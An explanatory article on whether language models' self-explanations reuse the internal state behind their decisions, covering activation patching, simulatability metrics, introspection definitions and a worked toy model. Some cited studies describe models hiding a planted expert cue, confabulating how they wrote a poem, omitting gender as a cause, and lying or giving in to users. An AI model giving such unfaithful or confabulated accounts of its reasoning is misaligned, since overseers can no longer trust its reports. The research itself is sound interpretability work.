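# When does a model's explanation use the same reasoning as its decision?

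## What does it mean for an explanation to use the same reasoning as a decision?

A large language model, a neural network that generates text, can answer a question and then, if asked, state why it gave that answer. This is a self-explanation, and it is post hoc if the model produces it after the answer. Developers and users rely on self-explanations to find faults in a model's behavior, to judge whether its stated reasons are its real ones, and to decide how far to trust it. These uses assume some causal link between the computation behind the answer and the computation behind the explanation. Finding out whether this link exists is a task for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations step by step.

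*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why reading a model's explanation is not enough to tell whether it used the same reasoning as the decision. The experiment took multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult test questions for language models, and added a sentence before each one saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a certain option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, the added sentence raised the rate at which three models chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study gave the expert as the reason in 1.8 percent of items or fewer, and the fourth did so in 6.4 percent. The computation that wrote the explanation may never have used the expert's opinion, or it may have used the opinion without naming it, and the transcripts look the same in both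 cases.

### From question to answer to explanation

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum"). It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and sends it through a stack of layers that revise it. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. Within each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. A position can read only from itself and earlier positions, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) stress in *PatchLens*, a tool that lets non-experts look inside such models. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks the next token from that distribution,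 appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Suppose a model answers a question with the single letter B. The decision pass is the computation that leads from the question to that letter. If the user then asks "Why did you choose B?", the model runs again for each token of its reply, and these runs together are the explanation pass. Each run predicts the next token, just as the run that produced B did, and nothing in the architecture marks the later tokens as a report on the earlier ones.

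However, the later pass can use vectors computed in the earlier one. In each attention layer, the model stores two vectors for every position, a key and a value. A later position compares its own query vector with the stored keys, and the match determines how much of each value it takes in. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes the store of these vectors, the key-value cache, as derived from the context and separate from the model's learned weights. Unlike the weights, the cache is specific to each conversation. So when the model writes "because", attention can draw on vectors from the positions where it processed the question and arrived at B.

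Some systems discard the cache and process the whole conversation again before they generate the explanation. The question's tokens still get the same activations, even though a request for an explanation now follows them, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. As the blogger nostalgebraist explains in *information flow in transformers*, running a transformer over a finished text in parallel is the same computation as running it one token at a time.

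This route is limited because a later position j can use h(i, ℓ), the vector at position i after layer ℓ, only from layer ℓ + 1 onward. If the decision pass establishes at layer 20 that the expert is qualified, the explanation pass can use this only from layer 21 onward. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) described this restriction, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) attributes to it some of the difficulty that transformers have in keeping track of a changing situation. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, point out that the only channel from the top of the network back to the bottom is the emitted token, which enters the next run as input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most about 17 bits. They conclude that when a shallow layer needs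 a result that emerged deep in the network, the model has to compute it again at an earlier layer or fail.

### Three senses of "same"

A transformer can easily compute a result again because it applies the same weights at every position. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) specifies that the feed-forward network in each layer acts on every position "separately and identically", and the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values are also the same at every position. If the model used some set of weights to infer from the question that the expert was qualified, it can use the same weights to infer this again from the question text at a token of the explanation, without using the earlier result.

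"The same reasoning" can mean three different things. It can mean *same state*, where the explanation pass reads the internal state left by that particular decision. An accountant justifying a total does this when she looks at the figure on her worksheet. It can mean *same weights*, where the parts of the network that made the decision run again for the explanation, as when she keys the entries into the same calculator again. Or it can mean *same algorithm*, where the explanation pass takes the same steps from the same inputs, perhaps on components that had no part in the decision, as when she hands the entries to a colleague who goes through the same steps on paper. These are separate properties rather than degrees of one, because a pass can read a stored result without repeating the steps that produced it.

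Every word a model writes comes from the same weights, so the *same weights* reading is informative only if it refers to a specific part of the network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behavior on a task. The substantive claim is that the model uses the same circuit to make the decision and to explain it.

Two experiments from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about whether a transformer reads an earlier result or recomputes it. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li (2026) gave models a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and an order's status. Li then changed the status by replacing the keys and values at the status field alone, leaving every later position as it was. The models still decided by the old status. When Li recomputed everything after the field, the decision followed the new one. The models had evidently worked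 out the conclusion while processing the prompt and stored it at later positions, especially at punctuation and line breaks. A small circuit read this stored conclusion when the models decided. Twelve attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) recovered 0.78 of the effect on the decision, while twelve random heads recovered almost none. When the models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, they went back to the status field itself, and replacing its keys and values was enough to change the decision.

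Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, found that a model usually recomputed a result instead of reading the one it had stored. Their prompts listed the values of several variables in lines of code, followed by an operation that swapped two of them. They took the attention keys and values at the operation line from a run with different starting values and put them into the run under study. A model that read the stored result would then have answered with the other run's value. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 1.3 percent of answers, and in 82 percent it redid the swap using the starting values in its prompt. The stored result was still readable, since versions of the model that Wu and Shomali trained to answer from the operation line alone returned it in 44 to 48 percent of answers. Neither experiment asked for explanations, but together they make it unsafe to infer from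 a stored result that the model uses it.

### Accurate and grounded

An explanation is accurate if its content matches what drove the decision, however it came to match. It is grounded if it causally depends on the internal state or process it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different explanation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it is both accurate and grounded. He gives the example of a model that may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. That report is accurate but not grounded. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, make the same distinction but call accuracy "faithfulness", a term other papers use differently.

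The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of a stimulus that influenced what they did. They proposed that people report on their own mental processes using prior theories about what plausibly causes what. On this account, people report correctly when the real cause happens to be conspicuous and plausible, without any direct access to those processes. A language model can learn many such theories from human writing. If it has learned that people tend to defer to experts, it can generate the correct explanation "I followed the expert" with no more access to how it decided than an outside observer has.

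In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it wrote the poem. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and falsely claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Comșa and Shanahan judge that the model was imitating the way human writers describe their work. A plausible explanation produced without access to what drove the output is a confabulation, even if it happens to be true. A few of the six steps, such as choosing a simple rhyme scheme, might loosely correspond to something that happened in the network, but the account would still not be grounded.

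### A worked example with four routes

A small artificial model makes these distinctions exact. It has three inputs, each of which is 0 or 1:

- c = 1 if the prompt quotes an expert as favoring option B;
- t = 1 if the expert is in the relevant field;
- s = 1 if the evidence favors B.

The model combines c and t into an internal variable, m = c AND t, which is 1 only when a relevant expert favors B. It answers B when m OR s is 1, and A otherwise. The variable m is a mediator, the term *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) uses for nodes that lie between an input and an output in a causal graph. The expert's opinion can affect the answer only through m.

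After it answers, the model either reports "I followed the expert" (1) or does not (0). It could arrive at this report by any of four routes:

1. it reads m;
2. it recomputes c AND t in a separate copy, m′, and reads that;
3. it reads c alone, so it reports following the expert whenever the prompt quotes one in favor of B;
4. it reads the answer alone, so it reports following the expert whenever the answer is B.

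By stipulation, a report counts as accurate when it equals m. This matters when m and s are both 1, because "I followed the expert" then counts as accurate even though the evidence alone would have produced B.

| c | t | s | m | Answer | Route 1: reads m | Route 2: recomputes m′ | Route 3: reads c | Route 4: reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
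| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Accurate** | | | | | **8 of 8** | **8 of 8** | **6 of 8** | **5 of 8** |

Routes 1 and 2 give the same report on every input, so questioning the model cannot distinguish them. Only route 1 reads the state that drove the decision. Which sense of "same" applies to route 2 depends on whether m′ comes from the weights that computed m, running again at a later position, or from different components that compute the same function. Route 4 is connected to m because m helps determine the answer, but the answer is the letter B whether m or s produced it.

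The accuracy scores also depend heavily on which inputs the model receives. A model that reads nothing and never mentions the expert scores 6 of 8, level with route 3 and ahead of route 4. If s is always 0, as when the quoted expert always backs an option the evidence does not support, route 4 makes no mistakes. Eftekharizadeh's questions come close to that condition. An explanation can also be grounded without being accurate. For example, a fifth route that reads m and reports the opposite would depend on m completely and be wrong on all eight inputs.

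Real networks need not follow a single route. Lindsey notes that a model judging whether it meant to say something could recompute from the raw text what it would have said, use a representation of its earlier intention, or attend to anything in between.

To separate route 1 from route 2, a researcher has to intervene inside the network. The standard method is activation patching: copying internal activations from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. One says that the Eiffel Tower is in, and the model continues with "Paris"; the other says that the Colosseum is in, and the model continues with "Rome". The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now says "Paris", that activation carried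 the information that distinguishes the two cases. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the effect of the patch as

d( M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)) ),

where M is the model, x the prompt under study, x′ the other prompt, h the activation at the chosen layer and position, and d some measure of the difference between two outputs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes the method as a variant of causal mediation analysis, because the patch sets a suspected mediator to the value it would have had on another input.

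With c = 1, t = 0 and s = 0, the artificial model answers A. Copying in m = 1 from a run with c = t = 1 changes the answer to B. The same patch has no effect when s = 1, because the evidence already makes the model answer B. The mediator is the same in both cases, and the measured effect differs only because of s. Vaidyanathan and Arbour (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this is a general feature of activation patching. The effect it assigns to a component also includes interactions with the states of other components, which can hide an important component or inflate its importance. Finding no effect on one set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a component does not matter.

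### The argument that language models cannot explain themselves

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues from the architecture of language models that no self-explanation can be grounded. When a user asks a model to explain an output, Sarkar writes, generating the explanation is "simply another execution of the language model", a series of next-token predictions and not a reflection on the process that led to the output. A true account of that process would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations involved in producing the output. If the model cannot access these while it generates the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them. Sarkar calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they stand outside the output they are about. The argument applies whether the user asks for the answer and explanation together or one after the other.

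The premise about execution is correct, and it is a useful corrective for anyone who takes "because" literally. But the conclusion depends on the "if". The model cannot access its training data when it generates E, and it has no obvious way to look up its own parameters. It can, however, use its earlier activations indirectly, because it computes keys and values from them and attention makes those keys and values available to every later run. All four routes in the worked example are "another execution", including the one that reads m. Sarkar also cites studies in which models misdescribed the reasons for their outputs. Those studies are good evidence that self-explanations are unreliable, but they don't show that self-explanations could never be grounded.

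The best reply is an experiment in *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, let them answer, and then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. If the document named the capital of France, a model would answer "Paris" and attribute the answer to the document. If the document was about snow, it would also answer "Paris", but attribute the answer to its own knowledge. The question and answer had the same tokens in both runs, so the researchers could copy the keys and values at those tokens from one run into the other once the answer was complete. Every report then switched to match the run the keys and values came from, although the document in the receiving run had not changed. No reports switched when the copy came from a run with the same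 kind of document, or when the researchers deleted or replaced the document after the answer.

In this setting, the later execution reads state that the earlier one left behind. The result is clean partly because the task is narrow. The report was a choice between two labels, the source question had a single wording, and the researchers kept only runs in which the unedited model had given the expected answer and report. They also could not determine whether the copied state records which source the model used or only which source was available. This matters a good deal because a report that reads "a relevant document was present" resembles route 3, which reads c, more than route 1.

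Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar dependence with a different method. They added a vector for a concept such as "death" to the activations of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the vector before the second turn, then asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. The words of the first turn were fixed in advance, so they gave no clue. When the prompt included a text on how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Without that text, it raised the probability only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The injection also shifted the answers to some tricky questions unrelated to introspection, by up to 25.8 points, so part of the effect may be a general disturbance. Still, the cache can evidently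 carry information about an earlier internal state into a later report, even if the model makes almost no use of it by default.

Training may widen that use. Li, Guo and colleagues accept that a model's explanation may be unrelated to the computation behind its decision. They trained models to describe internal features and predict the results of activation patching, and found that a model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This counts against the claim that models can never explain their own computation. It doesn't make a model's account of why it chose B more trustworthy if the model hasn't had this training. Such an account could have been produced by any of the four routes, so researchers such as Atkinson and colleagues now test directly whether an explanation reuses the decision's reasoning.

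## Is it enough that the explanation predicts the model's behavior?

The least demanding criterion is whether someone who reads the explanation can predict what the model would do on other inputs, regardless of what happens inside the network. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability, where a counterfactual is a changed version of the original input. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The explanation's precision is the share of such predictions that are correct, counting only the inputs for which the explanation implies an answer.

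In a study by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions, predictions based on explanations from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 matched the models' answers about 80 percent of the time, and the explanations that people found more convincing did not lead to more accurate predictions. But a reader might have predicted many of these answers without any explanation, so the accuracy of the predictions alone doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

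### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by having an observer predict twice. The observer first sees the original question, the model's answer and the changed question, and predicts the new answer with accuracy A₀. It then also sees the explanation and predicts with accuracy A₁. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

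NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An NSG of 1 means that the explanation made the observer's predictions perfect, 0 means that it didn't improve them, and a negative value means that it made them worse. Mayne and colleagues use NSG to measure faithfulness, and they call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs.

They applied it to 18 models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families. The models made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon quit, on seven datasets. For most datasets, the changed input was another real case that differed from the first in at most two features, which avoids artificial edits such as random word insertions. This gave 7,000 pairs of questions. Five language models served as observers.

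Explanations from all 18 models helped observers predict the models' behavior overall. For Qwen 3 32B, they raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2 to 81.4 percent, an NSG of 35.6 percent. Across the models, NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. It also varied by subject, from 42.8 percent on diabetes to 6.0 percent on dilemmas about whom a car should hit. On those dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30.4 percent. Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

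Some of the gain may have little to do with the model's reasoning. The observers tended to expect a different answer whenever the input changed. When the model's answer stayed the same, one observer wrongly predicted a change 35.4 percent of the time without the explanation and 18.2 percent with it. Any sensible argument for the original answer, even one the model didn't write, might have reduced these errors.

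### Comparing the model with an outsider

Nisbett and Wilson faced the same problem with people in 1977. In one experiment, subjects memorized word pairs that made certain later answers more likely. Learning "ocean–moon", for instance, made them more likely to name Tide as a detergent. The subjects then guessed which pairs had influenced them, and people who hadn't taken part guessed too. The two groups' guesses agreed closely, but neither group could tell which pairs had worked. Making the choice evidently gave the subjects no useful knowledge of its cause. This wouldn't follow if both groups had guessed well, because the subjects might then have known the cause directly while the outsiders inferred it.

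In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) count a process as introspection only if it yields information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that takes the same amount of computation or less. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. A causal chain links the report to the fever, but the report isn't introspective, because anyone else could have read the same thermometer.

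The study tested for this privileged self-access using sampling temperature, which controls how randomly software picks each token. Four models wrote sentences and judged whether their own temperature was high or low. They almost always said "high" when asked to write a crazy sentence and "low" when asked to write a factual one. Their judgments about themselves were no more accurate than other models' judgments about them, and neither beat chance. However, access to their own internal states could have helped little on this task, because software applies the temperature after the network has finished computing.

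Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. The advantage is small, since the substitutes preserved roughly nine-tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, for example, NSG fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent.

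The substitute models were also explaining their own answers and were never asked to explain the other model's. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short tenure, while Claude stressed her low salary and junior position. When her tenure and education increased, the two models gave different answers, and only the explanation from the model being predicted led the observers to the right answer. The two models evidently weighed the facts differently, and their explanations reflected this. An outsider who had studied GPT-5.2's past decisions might have noticed that it gave weight to tenure. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned facts about their own behavior in training, without introspecting.

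An outside model can predict a model's behavior from its history better than the model itself can. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used a history of their own behavior to predict what they would do, and their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. When Claude Sonnet 4 made predictions from the same histories, the correlation was 0.28.

### Training both on the same evidence

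A fairer comparison trains the model and the outsider on identical data about the same target. Li and colleagues did this on three tasks to test what they call the Privileged Access Hypothesis, the idea that models learn to explain themselves best. In the first task, the explainer received a feature (a direction in the target's activations) and described the inputs that activate it, such as "city names". In the second, it predicted the result of activation patching. In the third, it predicted whether deleting a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question would change the target's answer, and what the new answer would be.

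| Task | Target | Target explains itself | Another model explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (judge's score out of 100) | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | Llama-3-8B: 77.0; Qwen3-8B: 70.3 |
| Predict a patching result (percent exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | Llama-3.1-8B: 54.1 |
| Predict the effect of deleting a hint (percent exactly right) | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | Llama-3.1-8B: 58.1 |

The feature results suggest that the advantage comes from similarity, because a sibling model did as well as the target itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9 at first, but reached 74.1 when Li and colleagues started its training with a map that translated the target's activations into its own. Lindsey describes a related objection to earlier self-prediction experiments, which is that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself. He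 thinks a model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that these results don't show that it is aware of its own processing.

The hint task has the largest gap, and it may need even less. A copy of Qwen could find out what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question again without it. Llama can't do this reliably because its answers differ from Qwen's. Answering the question again would be a version of route 2 in the worked example, which never consults the original decision.

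Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such gap on a wider range of behavior. They searched for odd responses to real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 once the parameters "max" and "min" were renamed "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effects of such edits, both on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own. They don't know why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. One of their suggestions is that, with such varied tasks, both models were still learning the target's general habits, and that any private information the target had about itself would help only after that. Zeng, Assis and Wang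 (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, also improved models' predictions about themselves by training, but concluded that the gains did not consistently amount to introspection.

The most recent result again favors the model judging itself over outside models. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own transcripts in a separate "observer" role, including whether it had lied or given in to a user's opinion. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random case of misbehavior above a random innocent one, where 0.5 is chance. The observer averaged 0.907, while two larger outside models trained on the same data reached 0.684 and 0.647. But a more capable outside model that read the transcripts without this training scored 0.828, so comparing the observer only with the trained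 outside models greatly exaggerates its lead. The researchers leave open whether the observer introspects or has merely learned to model the assistant.

If the insider predicts better than the outsider, the model therefore has something the outsider lacks, but that may be its weights rather than a record of the decision. A tie doesn't prove that the insider lacks inner access. In the worked example, an outsider who knows the rule and can see c and t gets every case right, just as route 1 does by reading m. Karvonen and colleagues also found that inner access gave no advantage in predicting behavior when they let Claude Opus 4.8 use three tools that read Gemma's activations. Claude's AUROC was 0.808 to 0.812 with the tools and 0.814 without them.

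### When either cause would have been enough

Suppose c, t and s are all 1 in the worked example, so that a relevant expert and the evidence both favor B. Route 1 reads m and produces the report "I followed the expert". To check the report, a researcher deletes the expert, which sets c and therefore m to 0. The answer is still B because s is 1. By the deletion test, the expert made no difference and the report is wrong, even though it correctly gives the value of m.

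This is overdetermination, where two causes are present and either alone would have produced the effect. It affects the scores of all four routes. Across the eight possible inputs, deleting the expert changes the answer only when c = t = 1 and s = 0. The table compares each route's reports with m and with the result of the deletion test.

| How the model reports | Matches m | Matches the deletion test |
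|---|---|---|
| Route 1: reads m | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Route 2: recomputes m′ | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Route 3: reads c | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Route 4: reads the answer | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Never mentions the expert | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

A model that never mentions the expert now does as well as one that reads the mediator perfectly. Zeng and colleagues guard against a related problem by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor that always gives the most common answer. If a model's answers change in only 5 percent of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95 percent of the time but shows no self-knowledge.

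Overdetermined cases can remain even after the cases are balanced. In their hint experiments, Karvonen and colleagues used only responses that agreed with the hint. The hint had changed the answer in half of them, and the model would have given the same answer without it in the other half. This second half can include cases where the model ignored the hint and cases where it used the hint but had another sufficient reason. In the artificial model, these are c = 1, t = 0, s = 1 and c = t = s = 1. The deletion test gives both the same label, although m is 0 in the first and 1 in the second.

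"I followed the expert" would mislead a user who wants to know what the model would do without the expert, so it is fair to criticize the wording of an explanation that fails the deletion test in this way. A better explanation would be "the expert and the evidence were each enough". We can confirm this by changing two inputs at once, since the model still answers B if we remove only one reason but answers A if we remove both. Mayne and colleagues allow two features to differ partly because changing one at a time misses such interactions.

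Richer counterfactuals can thus deal with overdetermination, but they can't distinguish route 1 from route 2, because the two routes give the same reports on every input. To tell them apart, we have to change m itself, as in tests of grounding.

### What silence about a cause means

One of the moral dilemmas shows how hard it is to interpret an omission. GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would not actively intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men, so gender had changed the decision even though the explanation never mentioned it.

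As with the unmentioned expert in Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the explanation pass may never have used this cause, or it may have used it without naming it, perhaps because training discouraged admitting such causes. In the artificial model, a report that is always 0 could come from a network with no connection from m to the report, or from one that reads m and discards it at the last step. NSG is the same for both, but the remedies differ. Training might get the model to state the information if it reaches the explanation pass, but otherwise can only teach the model a better theory of its own behavior. The same ambiguity arises when a model omits a hint from reasoning it writes before answering.

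Asking a model directly whether a suspected cause affected its decision isn't reliable either. Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether removing a user's stated opinion would change their verdict on a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered "yes", whether or not the opinion had mattered, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered "no". After training, the larger model still answered "yes" in only 11 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered. But the probabilities it assigned to "yes" separated these cases from the others better than its answers did. Some information about the opinion's influence was affecting its output without changing its answer, so a "no" from this model was poor evidence that it lacked the information.

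### Is prediction what users need?

Defenders of the criterion can accept most of this. Mayne and colleagues argue that people value explanations mainly because they show how a model will behave around a given input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also treats simulatability as a measure of usefulness, and tests it with both people and language models. Chen and colleagues add that a perfect record of the computation may be useless to a reader. A model's raw weights describe its decision process completely, but nobody can use them to work out what it will do next. If a hospital wants to know whether a patient's age would change a diagnosis, route 2's correct report is more useful than a grounded report that is wrong.

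Mayne and colleagues go further and say that researchers should care about faithfulness "regardless of causality". They expect explanations to play a smaller causal role in producing answers as models become able to do more reasoning without writing it down. This argument is about whether the explanation influenced the answer, so it doesn't settle whether the explanation is grounded, meaning that the state behind the answer influenced the explanation.

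An explanation's usefulness also depends on the reader. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations raised the weaker observers' accuracy by 11 to 12 points and the two strongest observers' accuracy by about 5. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior, and the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, often with specific and confident claims that were false. Whether an explanation uses the same reasoning as the decision doesn't depend on who reads it, so a score that changes with the reader is not a measure of that.

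Predictions are also easiest to check when users need them least because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model on the changed input can see the answer without an explanation. Explanations matter more when no clean experiment is available, for example when a developer wants to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test. The developer then has to rely on how the model produced its explanation. Route 2 is a poor source here because it reports what the model's rule implies for the input. If the decision pass once missed the expert's credentials and m came out as 0, route 2 would still report that the model had followed the expert.

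## Must the explanation depend on the state that drove the decision?

Route 2 passes every test of prediction because such tests never touch the inside of the network. A stricter criterion, internal counterfactual dependence, applies grounding to the decision itself: if the state behind the decision had been different, the explanation would have been different too. Let x be the prompt, m the state behind the decision, y the answer and r the explanation. The explanation depends on the state if, for some other value m′,

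r(x; m ← m′, y) ≠ r(x; m, y).

The arrow means the researcher sets the state by hand, as in activation patching. The prompt and answer are the same on both sides.

### Running the test on the four routes

Suppose c = t = 1 and s = 0 in the worked example, so a relevant expert favors B and the evidence does not. Then m = 1, the model answers B, and all four routes produce the report "I followed the expert". The table shows what happens to the reports when a researcher intervenes.

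| Intervention | Answer | Route 1: reads m | Route 2: recomputes m′ | Route 3: reads c | Route 4: reads the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set m to 0 | A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Set m to 0 and hold the answer at B | B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the expert from the prompt (c = 0) | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting m to 0 changes the reports of routes 1 and 4. Route 4 has no access to m, but it reads the answer, which has changed from B to A. If we hold the answer at B while setting m to 0, only route 1's report changes. Without this step, we would credit a model with access to its own reasoning when it had only read its own answer.

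The simplest way to hold the answer fixed is to write the letter B into the transcript, whatever the model would have said. In a real network this may not be enough, because the network computes a preference for A or B before software picks the letter, and later positions can attend to that preference. With m and s both at 0, the preference is for A even if the transcript contains B, so a route that reads the preference would change its report without reading m. It is safer to use a prompt with s = 1, the kind of overdetermined case that misleads the deletion test. The evidence then keeps both the preference and the letter at B after m changes, although in a real network the preference might still weaken.

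Route 2 fails the test even though it is right on every input. It may still share the decision's weights or algorithm, so failing rules out only the *same state* sense of "the same reasoning".

### Two definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Gemini's account of writing its elephant poem does not qualify because it probably lacks such a link. They give an example that does qualify, in which Gemini judges its own sampling temperature, a task Song and colleagues also used. At a low temperature, Gemini wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and judged the temperature "LOW". At a high one, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and judged it "HIGH". The temperature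 is causally linked to the judgment because it shaped the sentence on which Gemini based that judgment.

However, this is route 4, because the temperature affects the judgment only through the text. If we kept the sentence and changed only the temperature, the network would compute the same probabilities for the next word. Comșa and Shanahan recognize that one model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier text itself. They asked for the sentence and the judgment in a single response to limit this problem, but we could give another model half a response just as easily.

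Lindsey's definition excludes such cases. It adds two conditions to accuracy and grounding. The first, internality, requires the state to influence the report inside the network, without passing through text the model has already produced. The second, metacognitive representation, requires the model to register a fact about its own state before reporting it. Suppose we ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". It might begin "I am thinking about", which is a normal way to answer the question, and then say "love" because of the push. The report would be true and caused by an internal state, but nothing in the network would have represented the thought as a thought. Lindsey looks for indirect signs of such a representation but acknowledges that he doesn't demonstrate one.

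An explanation needs grounding and internality to use the same state as the decision. The test enforces internality by holding the answer fixed. Accuracy is a separate requirement, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on the explanation. Metacognitive representation is a stronger requirement than using the same state. In route 1, the model copies m, the state that produced the answer, into the report, but no part of the model represents m as one of its own states.

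### Causal bypassing

In the last row of the table, removing the expert from the prompt changes all four reports, including those of the routes that never read m. An intervention may change the state and also change the report by a path that avoids the state. Morris and Plunkett (2025) called this problem causal bypassing, as Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Experiments that add or remove a cue in the prompt are always open to it, because the explanation pass can read the prompt too.

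Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, has the same weakness. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts. The models then reported these weights accurately. But training a model to give weight to price, for example, may also leave it with a stored fact that it does so. The decision could use the weighting while the report uses the stored fact. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports might reflect stored self-knowledge.

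Injecting a concept into the activations seems to guard better against bypassing. A vector for "bread" has no obvious connection to injection, so it shouldn't be able to directly produce the statement "I detect an injected thought". Morris and Plunkett considered this the strongest existing test against bypassing. But their argument covers only the statement that an injection took place. When the model names bread, the vector may simply be making that word more likely.

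### Concept injection

Lindsey made a vector for a word by recording a model's activations at the end of the request "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the vector to the activations at one layer while the model read the question and answered it.

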